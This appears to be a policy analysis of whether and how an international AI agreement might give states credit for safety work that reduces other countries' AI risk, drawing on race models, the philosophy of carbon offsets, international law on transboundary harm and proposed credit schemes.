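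| Danger the tool removes (f) | Risk if the five teams keep their precautions | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |

The 10% tool makes the race slightly more dangerous, while the 50% tool makes it much safer even though the teams drop every precaution. An assessor who assumed that the teams' behaviour stays the same would credit the 10% tool with an 8-percentage-point reduction in risk that didn't happen.

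This changes if an agreement already requires the teams to take enough precautions to hold the risk at, say, 40%. The tool's 10% reduction then lowers the risk to 36%, because the teams can't cut back on precautions. If they receive the improvement as an offset, they can take fewer precautions, and the risk returns to 40%. Permission to cut back therefore matters only when the agreement requires more precautions than the teams would otherwise take.

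A reward could instead reduce the effect of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which affects behaviour in the same way as lower enmity. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the teams value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity is effectively halved. In the five-team race, this lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, the same reduction as halving the cost of precautions. An agreement could apply this idea by giving states that contribute to safety a share of what the leading state earns from AI.

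### When a safer technology is used sooner

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, directly models risk compensation between states. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and the one behind may catch up. Each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives a payoff of −e (where e is less than 1), and winning gives a payoff of 0. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

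Making the powerful version safer makes each use less likely to end in disaster, but it may also lead a state that had been waiting, or using the weaker version, to use the powerful one.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the powerful version carries a 21% chance of disaster, both states hold off, and deploy only weaker versions if the follower catches up. The race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If safety research cuts the danger of the powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even a cut to 6% would leave the race slightly more dangerous than it was without the research.

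Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs when the two states are level, within certain ranges of the other parameters. They rely on calculations for a race with a leader and a follower. They also look only at the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so states that fail to coordinate on it would do worse.

Safety research can help more when states are bitter rivals than when they are only moderately hostile. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version of a technology, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Moderately hostile states are more likely to be holding back, and a safer technology could lead them to hold back less. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

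The model contains no credits, but one is easy to add. If an agreement banned the powerful version until a state had fully mastered it, the risk would stay at 4% after the improvement to 16%. If the state behind the improvement could use its credit to get the ban lifted, and its rival then did the same, the risk would return to 17%. Funding the research another way would avoid this.

### Which competitor to help

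Credits can also take the form of resources for AI development, such as cheaper access to chips. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine the effects of lowering the price of computing power for one competitor or for all.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster wipes out the prize and may cost every developer something extra. In the main version, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

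s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is the compute it spends on safety and p is its performance. A is how productive safety spending is, α how well safety scales with compute, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance itself scales with compute at a rate β.

If the developers are identical, making compute cheaper for all of them raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above α/β. Giving every participant in an agreement cheap chips as a reward could therefore reduce safety if powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

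Subsidizing only one developer can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. If the size of the prize is fixed, a very large subsidy makes the world safer, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy can lower safety, and sometimes no subsidy is best.

Giving a credit to whoever takes safety most seriously isn't always the right choice. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, helping the more worried one is better. If their views are closer, it may not be. Helping the more cautious developer may lead its rival to cut corners to keep up. When one developer expects to suffer more from a disaster, subsidising the other was safer in many of the cases they tried. They tested these claims by computer on a large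 set of parameter values but did not prove them.

The paper doesn't report what happens when safety research becomes more productive for everyone, but one can work it out from the equations. Suppose two identical developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, α and β are 0.5, θ is 1, and a disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize. If A rises by 10%, the developers shift some spending from safety to performance, which offsets roughly two fifths of the improvement, so s rises by only about 5.7%. A credit paid in cheap compute would have a further effect, which would depend on who received it, as above.

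### Pacing against a rising safety threshold

The models so far treat safety as a choice that requires giving something up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models the race between two firms described earlier, safety is instead a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible only while the leader's capability is above it. Each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1. Its profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

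Two patterns of behaviour stand out. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level advance exactly as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh, the economists who built the model, prove which of these can be an equilibrium. In the simplest case, where the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
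- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are possible.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.45. If g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms can pace. Faster safety research makes the firms more cautious because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

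If a state instead supplies a defence that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, and λ falls from 0.45 to 0.15 while g stays at 0.8, the firms race again. They faced no risk while they paced, but now face a hazard of 0.15 for as long as the race lasts. By this logic, credit for raising the threshold is safer than credit for reducing the danger of crossing it. That conclusion goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh claim, since their model has no credits and nobody in it can influence g.

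Pacing resembles an offset in one respect, since each unit of progress on safety allows one more unit of capability. This does no harm in the model because everyone knows where the threshold is. If assessors overestimated the threshold and firms advanced in step with the estimate, they would stay above the true threshold by a constant amount and the hazard would never go away.

### How much of the gain a race gives back

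The most recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), quantifies risk compensation. It extends the model of safety research described earlier from one developer to three. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, while 5% always goes to safety. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, one of them wins a commercial prize. A year's lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

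Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. It also knows that a month's delay would help its rivals win. Gan proves that developers in such a race demand a larger cut in hazard for each month of delay than they would if a common rule set everyone's pace. In the baseline, they accept a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under a common rule. They spend half their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, rather than about 6% under a common rule.

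Gan then makes safety research more productive for everyone:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep their pace | Compute they choose for capability research | Risk after they respond | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 44.0% | 29% |

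The developers offset between a quarter and a third of the gain, so most of it remains, much as on the roads. These shares come from the calibration, not from a proof. Gan again starts from the forecasters' 75% and sets the importance of winning so that the developers choose to spend 50% on research.

Gan's model has no credits either, but the second row shows how a credit could raise the risk. The improvement would lower the hazard by 0.39 if nobody changed pace, but it lowers it by only 0.30 because development speeds up. If assessors grant an offset of 0.39 without subtracting the effect of that speed-up, and states use all of it for extra development, the probability of catastrophe ends up at 77%, which is higher than before the improvement.

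On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan models the effect of more safety work without a speed limit by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. The developers respond by moving as much compute as they can into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. A credit for safety work would therefore reduce risk far more if it were added to a limit on development than if it replaced one.

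### Credit for revealing who is ahead

Rivals learn from shared evaluations how capable each other's systems are, and this can change the race even if the tests find nothing dangerous. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 face a 50% risk of disaster if neither knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if each knows both.

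Other models support the opposite conclusion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a military technology. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, publishing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival reacts, so for intermediate levels of risk, pacing continues only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators who see internal models could shorten the delay.

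The disagreement probably comes from what the players can do with the information. In the first model they make one choice and can't retaliate, while firms in the last model can punish a rival that speeds up. States under an agreement would be more like those firms, which is a reason to give credit for openness about capabilities. That reason is weaker for states that have no agreement to enforce.

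### Free-riding and hoarding

Refusing credit also affects behaviour, because a state may leave safety work to others if it earns nothing for doing it. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model this for researchers who decide whether to follow a safety or ethics norm. Each member of a group can give up a share of its resources to cooperate. If too few do, everyone in the group risks losing a share of their resources. Members tend to copy those who do better. In simulations, cooperation was more likely when groups were small, when cooperating required few resources, and when members thought the risk of failure was high.

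A credit might lead a state to contribute when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose cooperation costs a state 10% of its resources, and a failure would cost it 30% on average. If there is a 20% chance that its contribution decides the outcome, contributing saves it only 6% on average, so it doesn't contribute. A credit worth 5% would make contributing worthwhile. In a larger group, where the chance might be only 5%, the credit would have to be worth more than 8.5%.

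If assessors announce that credited work has made AI much safer, other states may see less reason to fund more of it.

States may also do the research and keep the results secret. Suppose publishing a method would be worth $50 million to a state by making foreign systems safer, but would cost it $80 million by helping rivals build better models and narrow its lead. The state keeps the method secret unless a credit is worth more than $30 million. If the method didn't help rivals build better models, the state would publish it without a credit, much as the United States shared its early nuclear weapon locks. A credit for publication is therefore most likely to bring out the results that most help rivals build better models.

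Unpublished results can also be useful in negotiations. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully and checks that they aren't diverting material to weapons. If the leader had already published those discoveries to earn a credit, it would have less to offer in return for restraint. The world would benefit from the discoveries sooner, but the two sides might not reach a deal.

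Gan's results suggest that secrecy about *capability* research is a large part of the problem. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them together, and none could get ahead. Gan proves that they would then slow down to the pace a common rule would set. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. It would be rash to rely on this result to give credit for publishing dangerous capabilities.

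A badly designed credit can cause hoarding too. Suppose credits expire after a year, and a state has a finished tool that would remove 10 units of hazard annually. The state is well below its limit now but plans a large training run in two years. If it publishes the tool today, the credit will expire before the training run, so it waits. Developers everywhere go without the tool for two years, which leaves 20 units of hazard that it would have removed. The state then publishes the tool and uses the credit to justify the training run.

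## Whether a contribution can cancel a duty not to endanger others

Suppose state A's frontier development adds 10 units of risk to the world, its safety work removes 10 units elsewhere, and the assessors have measured both correctly. The total risk is the same as if A had done neither. Has A met its duty not to endanger other people?

Philosophers have debated much the same question about carbon offsets, mostly as it applies to individuals. Lawyers have worked out what a state owes its neighbours when it allows dangerous activities on its territory. Apart from one recent law article, none of this work was written with AI in mind.

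### The case for saying yes

The best-known defence of offsets is Broome's *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), which separates duties of goodness, to make the world better, from duties of justice, which people have towards particular individuals. A surgeon who kills a visitor and uses her organs to save five patients makes the world better but wrongs the visitor. Broome thinks most greenhouse gas emissions by rich people are also unjust, because rich people emit knowingly, mostly for their own benefit, and don't compensate the victims. He cites a rough estimate that one year of a rich person's emissions shortens other people's lives by a day or two in total.

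Broome recommends offsets, though such a view might seem to rule them out. Offsetting, he writes, "is a way to avoid harming in the first place", so someone who adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to the air and also causes the removal of a tonne has no harm to make up for. Compensation would not work nearly as well, because the victims live all over the world, many of them in the future, and nobody knows how much each should get. Offsetting only requires knowing how much gas to remove.

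By the same reasoning, a state with no net effect on risk has left people as safe as they were, rather than endangering them and then making up for it. Refusing the offset may also leave people less safe. If state A would remove 30 units of risk in return for permission to add 10, and would otherwise do neither, refusing leaves 20 more units of risk than accepting.

Broome makes this argument about individuals, and he thinks governments also have a duty of goodness. A rich government that could cheaply make the world safer would therefore not have done enough by reducing the net risk it imposes on others to zero.

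The argument also relies on justice more than it may seem to. Broome points out that offsets cost a few hundred dollars a year, and that a charity could do far more good by spending that money on treating tuberculosis. If only the total good mattered, A could claim credit for curing tuberculosis and count that against the danger from its models. Most supporters of AI offsets would presumably reject that trade, which suggests they too think A owes something specific to the people its models endanger.

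The low price of offsets makes some philosophers suspicious. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) denies that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting. If the two were equivalent, an average American could emit more than three times the global average with a clear conscience for $210 a year.

### Changing who is at risk

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson uses Broome's own idea of justice to argue against him. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that a Sunday drive might cause a storm, while the offset for that drive might prevent a drought elsewhere. If the driver has a duty to each person, sparing one person a drought does not fulfil the duty to another who drowns in the storm.

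Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply with the example of a lottery. Everyone has a numbered ball in a bag, and the person whose number is drawn will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag just before the draw will probably change who that is, but everyone's chance stays the same, so shaking it imposes no risk on anyone. They assess risk by each person's prospect, meaning the possible outcomes, the harm in each and how likely each one is. Emitting and offsetting can likewise change who suffers without worsening anyone's prospect.

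Their other example is a river where motorboats release a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg goes boating and runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat releases. Greg goes boating on the same river but runs his machine in a different one. He too leaves the total amount of toxin unchanged, but people downstream on the first river are now in more danger, and it is not clear how he could justify this to them by pointing to the toxin he removed from the second.

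Timing is a bigger problem for offsetting AI risk than for offsetting carbon emissions. Barry and Cullity accept that offsets usually take effect later than the emissions, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that this hardly matters. They calculate that a one-year delay would leave about a thousandth of the harm from a lifetime's emissions not offset, or four hours of lost life instead of six months. A dangerous AI model might pose most of its risk within three years. If the risk is spread evenly over that time and A's safety tool arrives a year after the model, a third of the risk has passed before the tool takes effect, and the tool can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

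Barry and Cullity also judge risk by the evidence an agent should have had at the time. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if the bullet hits nobody. A government should know from carbon credits how unreliable estimates of offsets can be. If it allows a more dangerous training run because of an optimistic estimate of its own offset, it is reckless even if the estimate turns out to be right.

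### Removing a danger or stopping someone else from adding one

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) distinguish two kinds of offset. Offsetting by sequestering removes the dangerous substance from the environment, for example with an extractor. Offsetting by forestalling stops someone else from adding it, for example by paying a neighbour to cancel a boat trip. They argue that sequestering can make a risky activity permissible but forestalling generally can't. Broome disagrees, and recommends paying for wind farms and efficient cookstoves, which mostly prevent other people's emissions.

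Barry and Cullity compare the risk after someone acts with the risk in several baseline situations, and they require that the person not impose excessive risk by any of these comparisons. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* sets out the three main baselines. To apply them to AI, suppose the world already faces 100 units of danger, a developer in state B is about to add 10, and state A wants to add 10 through its own training.

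| What A does besides its training | Danger afterwards | Baseline | Danger in the baseline | Risk A has imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 10 units of existing danger | 110 | Standard: A does neither | 110 | 0 |
| Removes 10 units it already had a duty to remove | 110 | Moralized: A does its duty but doesn't train | 100 | 10 |
| Pays B's developer to cancel | 110 | Attributional: neither A nor B adds any danger | 100 | 10 |

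The final danger is 110 in each case, but A offsets its training only by removing existing danger beyond what it already owed. If A pays B's developer to cancel a training run, people are no worse off than if A had done nothing, but A is now endangering them instead of B.

The moralized baseline resembles the test of additionality, except that it depends on what A *should* have done rather than what A *would* have done without the credit. Suppose A promised in an earlier treaty to pay for testers abroad and never did. If A finally pays in order to earn a credit, the contribution is additional, but it can't offset anything because A already owed it.

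Most contributions a state might make to AI safety are forestalling. Alignment research, and tests that lead a foreign developer to repair its model, lower the risk that other developers would otherwise impose. Defences against models that anyone can already download are closer to sequestering, because that danger already exists, but even these protect only the people who adopt them and don't remove the danger for everyone. If Barry and Cullity are right, much effective safety work could not offset the danger a state itself creates.

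Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's test is too strict. Suppose a river contains 1,000 units of toxin, a neighbour is about to add 100, and a boater wants to add 100 more. The boater could spend $100 to extract 100 units, which would leave 1,100 in the river. Or the boater could pay the neighbour $50 to stay home and spend $50 to extract 50 units, which would leave 1,050. The test allows the first plan and forbids the second, although the second is better for everyone downstream.

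Berkey suggests instead that the boater should spend at least the cost of full extraction on whatever mix of methods reduces the danger most. If nobody has an extractor, the boater should not go out, even if the neighbour would stay home for a small fee. Otherwise the boater would be taking advantage of the neighbour's wrongdoing.

This is a good reason to be wary of offsets between rival states. The more reckless B is, the more danger A can easily remove by helping B, and so the more danger A is allowed to create. Berkey's rule would prevent this, but it may also rule out offsets for the worst AI risks, because it is hard to think of an existing danger that A could remove to make up for the chance of losing control of its own model.

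### When the tools protect mainly rich countries

Suppose country A's AI development adds one unit of risk to each of ten other countries. A also publishes defensive tools, but only the five richer countries have the engineers to install them.

| | Risk added by A's development | Risk removed by A's tools | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five richer countries | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Each of the five poorer countries | 1 | 0 | +1 |
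| All ten together | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Broome's argument doesn't support the view that A has met its duty, though someone who cares only about the total would say it has. The argument depends on carbon dioxide mixing in the air, so that a tonne removed anywhere cancels a tonne added anywhere, for everybody. Software patches don't mix like this, so A is in the same position as Greg. If A has a duty of justice towards the people in each country, it has wronged those in the five poorer ones. Broome's reasoning and Barry and Cullity's lead to the same result here.

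A could reply that it has at least met its duty to the richer countries. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) similarly argues that offsetting can fulfil some of an emitter's duties to particular people, even if not all of them. This gives A a reason to publish the tools, but it doesn't justify the increased danger to a poorer country.

Two papers also offer arguments for letting offsets shift harm from some people to others. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson argues that such shifts need not be unjust and that people can't avoid causing them anyway. But carbon offsets mostly shift harm in ways nobody can predict, while anyone could foresee that A's tools would help the countries with engineers. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey argues that people who are unjustly well off have a weaker claim to compensation when resources are limited.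 This might excuse a state that endangered rich countries and spent its money on protecting poor ones, but A has done the reverse.

A could fix the problem by removing one unit of risk from each of the ten countries instead of two units from each of the richer five. The total reduction would be the same, and nobody's prospects would be worse. This approach would probably cost more, because A would also have to pay people to install the tools in the poorer countries.

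If the danger is instead a single catastrophe that would affect everyone equally, and A's research reduces its likelihood by as much as A's training increases it, nobody's risk changes. But the research would mostly work by making other developers' models safer, which is forestalling. An AI offset can therefore fail in two ways. Defences against local harms, such as attacks on hospitals, may protect people other than those A endangers. Research against global catastrophes protects everyone, but mostly by preventing risks that others would have imposed.

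### What a state owes its neighbours under international law

Under the no-harm rule, a state must not let activities on its territory cause significant damage to other states. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what this requires in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). A state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. This duty covers activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, and many people see frontier AI as one of them.

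The articles cover only harm that comes from an activity's physical consequences. In the Commission's example, an accidental explosion is a risk of a weapons depot itself, but the later use of the weapons in a war is not a consequence of storing them. By analogy, the articles might not cover a criminal's misuse of a model that A's developers released. It is also unclear whether training a model would count as a physical activity under the articles.

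The standard is due diligence, which requires a state to make its best efforts but not to guarantee that no harm occurs. This differs from a limit on net risk. Suppose state A lets its developers train dangerous models without any risk assessment and offsets the danger by publishing excellent patches. Its net effect on risk may be zero, but it has not been diligent. If state B supervises its developers closely and one of them still has an accident that nobody could have foreseen, B has probably met the standard, even though it increased net risk.

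A state can't excuse itself by pointing to its own weak laws. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed damages from Britain over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care a government ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the stricter American definition and said that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend insufficient laws. A government that had no legal power to stop a reckless AI developer would be unlikely to persuade such a tribunal that this excused it.

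Article 10 might give some support to an offset. It says that when the state hosting a risky activity negotiates with the states the activity may affect, they are to seek an equitable balance of interests, and one factor is the activity's overall advantages. A could argue that its safety tools are one of the advantages of having a frontier industry. However, the tools would have to come from the activity itself, so a separate research grant would hardly fit. According to an International Law Commission document, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject also thought that an earlier version of this article "did not subtract from" the duty of due diligence.

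The articles are not a treaty, but the duty behind them is part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The Court held that the duty covers global harm to which every state contributes, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and said that its requirements vary with a state's capabilities. States with more wealth and expertise can therefore be expected to take more care at home.

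The Court lists precautionary measures, risk assessments, and notifying and consulting other states among the elements of due diligence. In describing the duty, it does not suggest that a state could skip these in return for doing good abroad. It also recognises a separate customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. If states had a similar duty for AI, A might already owe other states the tests and warnings it shares. In that case, under Barry and Cullity's moralized baseline, sharing them could not also cancel the danger from A's models.

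According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *A landmark climate verdict* (2025), the Court held that states owe these climate obligations to the international community as a whole. If the same were true for AI, the five richer countries could not release A from its duty on behalf of the five poorer ones.

But the opinion's reasoning applies only partly to AI. The opinion concerns the environment, and the Court's standard is strict because it considers the risk "indisputably established". Scientists agree less about catastrophic risk from AI.

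Work abroad *can* count towards due diligence if it reduces the danger from A's own models. For example, A might give its neighbours a tool that detects attacks that use a model released by A's developers. The tool would be one of A's measures to minimise the risk it creates, and assessors would simply attribute a lower hazard to A.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences. They consider this a general principle of international law and conclude from it that the right to life requires states to act against the threat from AI. Their argument doesn't depend on settled science, so it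 could apply where the reasoning of the climate opinion might not.

Both steps are open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, which makes it harder to show what A owes to foreigners. If the argument succeeds, A must regulate its developers whether or not it gets credit, and funding research doesn't release it from that duty.

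### Accountability and the cost of refusing credit

Even if an offset were fair and legal, it could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Blomquist and colleagues have the same worry about treating AI safety as a global public good. One approach they discuss is to build safety rules nationally or regionally before making them global, which keeps it clear which government is responsible for what. In nuclear power, for example, the accident at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States, which later contributed to international standards.

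An offset moves part of that responsibility abroad. Suppose A's developers go ahead with the training run, but A's balance of zero depends on hospitals in other countries installing its patches, and many of them don't. A can say it supplied what it promised, and the hospitals can say they never agreed to make up for the danger from A's models.

The main reply to this worry is that the states that create the most danger are often also best able to reduce it. Refusing them credit keeps responsibilities clear, but it gives those states less reason to help, and people in poorer countries might then face more risk.

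Broome takes a similar view of climate politics. He would prefer rich emitters to bear the cost of reducing their emissions, but years of failed negotiations persuaded him to aim for a deal that compensates them in full. He compares this to paying someone to stop hurting you every day, which may leave you better off but is still unjust. Countries at risk might sensibly make such a deal with A without accepting that A has met its duty to them. They would have to agree to it themselves, and the five poorer countries in the example would have no reason to do so.

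The reply is a good argument for giving A some credit, but a weaker one for an offset. A payment in kind or an extra vote would also reward A for helping, and A would still have to control the danger from its own models. The parties would need an offset only if A refused to help without permission to put other people at more risk. In that case they would be giving in to A's bargaining power, and they should at least make sure that the people who bear the extra risk also get A's help.

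## Rules for giving credit in an AI agreement

To credit safety work, governments need a rule for what a state submits, who checks it and what the state gains. No published proposal seems to credit states directly for lowering the risk from other countries' AI, but several plans for AI treaties and markets contain parts of such a rule and can be compared with five possible designs.

The earlier example of three states can test all five. State A has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, B has a 5% chance and C has a 1% chance. Suppose the agreement forbids each state from exceeding its current risk. A wants to train a system that would raise its own risk to 12%, and it can also help B lower its risk to 2.8%. The help would remove as much hazard (0.022) as the training would add.

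### Full offsetting

To get an offset, A submits evidence that B's developers use its tools and an estimate of how much hazard the tools have removed. Independent assessors check the estimate, consider what would have happened without A, and confirm that no other state has claimed the same reduction. If they accept the full 0.022, A may add that much hazard at home and go ahead with the training.

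Any overestimate of the reduction then leads to extra risk, as overestimated carbon credits led to extra emissions. Even if the assessors estimate the reduction correctly, the world is no safer unless A leaves some of its credit unused.

If states can sell their credits, the total risk can also grow without anyone breaking a rule. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, explain why by comparing two kinds of pollution market. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes the total number of allowances that companies can trade. Under a baseline-and-credit system, every company that pollutes less than a set baseline earns new credits, so the number of credits has no limit.

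Suppose each state has a baseline of 100 units of risk. State A creates 130 units, B creates 90 and C creates 80, for a total of 300. B and C earn 30 credits between them, and A buys them all. A fourth state, D, then starts a frontier programme that creates 70 units. D earns 30 credits for being below the baseline and sells them to A, which increases its risk to 160. The total is now 400. Under cap-and-trade with 300 allowances, D would have had to buy 70 allowances from the other states.

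Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies compete, so their scheme limits the power that companies use to run models, not the danger from training them. A company's free allowance is its output in computing operations, times a benchmark for the power each operation should need, times a factor that the regulator can raise or lower. A company that doubles its output also doubles its allowance, so the total allowance falls only if the benchmark falls faster than output grows.

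Their model also helps to show what would happen if an agreement paid for safety work in allowances. A company chooses how much computing to use, x, by weighing better performance against a cost of a per unit. Its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly performance improves with computing. If the company can buy and sell allowances at a price b, its best choice becomes

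x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

A company's free allowance doesn't appear in the second formula because the company can sell any extra allowances it receives, so using them costs as much as buying them. But extra allowances would lower the price for everyone. If k and a are both 1, a price of 3 cuts each company's computing from 1 to 0.5. If credits for safety work add enough allowances to lower the price to 1.25, each company uses 0.67, a third more than at a price of 3. An agreement that rewards safety work with allowances should therefore take them from a reserve inside the cap.

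### An offset with a cap and a safety floor

A could submit the same claim under a rule with two limits. A cap limits how much hazard a state may cancel with credits, and a safety floor sets a minimum domestic standard that credits cannot replace. Suppose the cap is 0.011, about half of the hazard A removed from B, and the floor requires every state to keep its own risk at or below 11%. A may then raise its own risk to 11%, but not to 12%.

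If hazards add up, the cap leaves the world with about half the benefit of A's help. If the least safe state sets the risk for everyone, A's help doesn't reduce global risk, but the floor keeps that risk at or below 11%.

The floor makes the assessors' job harder because they must estimate A's total risk as well as the change it made in B, and a change is usually easier to estimate. In practice, the floor would probably be a list of measures, such as tests before each release and strong protection against theft. A state could take every measure on the list while its risk kept rising. States that had used up their credits would also press for a higher cap.

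In February 2026, Christoph proposed a scheme for companies, rather than states, that combines a cap with a reward for safety. A regulator limits the total computing power for the riskiest training runs and issues tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier, which falls as the developer's safeguards improve. A run that needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1 needs only 80 at 0.8. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make cheating cost more than compliance.

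If the regulator fixes the number of permits at 1,000, developers can use 1,000 units of computing power at a multiplier of 1, or 1,250 units at a multiplier of 0.8. Total risk stays the same only if the safeguards remove a fifth of the risk per unit. If they remove only a tenth, total risk rises by 12.5%.

The scheme doesn't reward developers for helping others. If a developer in A publishes a safeguard and one in B installs it, B's developer gets the lower multiplier. This is a good way to encourage uptake, and B's developer might even pay for a safeguard that saved it enough permits. But the multiplier gives A's developer no reason to publish one for free.

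### Separate accounts

With separate accounts, A files two reports, one on the danger from its own developers and one on what it has contributed to safety elsewhere. Different assessors check them, and a surplus in the second can't make up for a shortfall in the first, so A has to stay at 10% and also help B.

This design never permits a state to create more danger. Its weakness is that A gains nothing from good work beyond fulfilling its duty. A may choose the cheapest work that counts, stop at the minimum, or refuse to join the agreement.

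The parties could add a reward for doing more than the minimum. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from an American advocacy group, suggests a similar reward for companies, a 25% tax credit for security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company must spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, apart from sensitive details. If the credit covers only the increase, a company that goes from $100 million to $120 million and stays there earns $5 million once. A company that alternates between $140 million and $100 million spends the same on average but earns $10 million every second year. A fixed minimum for each state would remove this advantage, because doing more in one year would not raise the next year's target.

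Two draft treaties resemble separate accounts because they limit development and offer no exchange, but neither has a proper second account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than developers used for some models in 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

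The draft treaty addresses safety work in three ways, but none gives a state credit for it. First, the treaty's technical body may exempt activities such as safety evaluations from the training limits, but it must supervise them, and either the United States or China can veto the exemption. A state that does a lot of this work gets no extra allowance for other activities. Second, all parties must support research on verifying how others use their chips, with the details left to an annex. Third, the parties might relax the limits after researchers had solved alignment problems for years, which would reward every state equally.

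The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, and states may not fund or publish any such research that the technical body bans. Some alignment methods could be banned because they also improve performance. A credit for publishing safety research would then reward something the treaty forbids, so the parties would need to decide which rule takes precedence.

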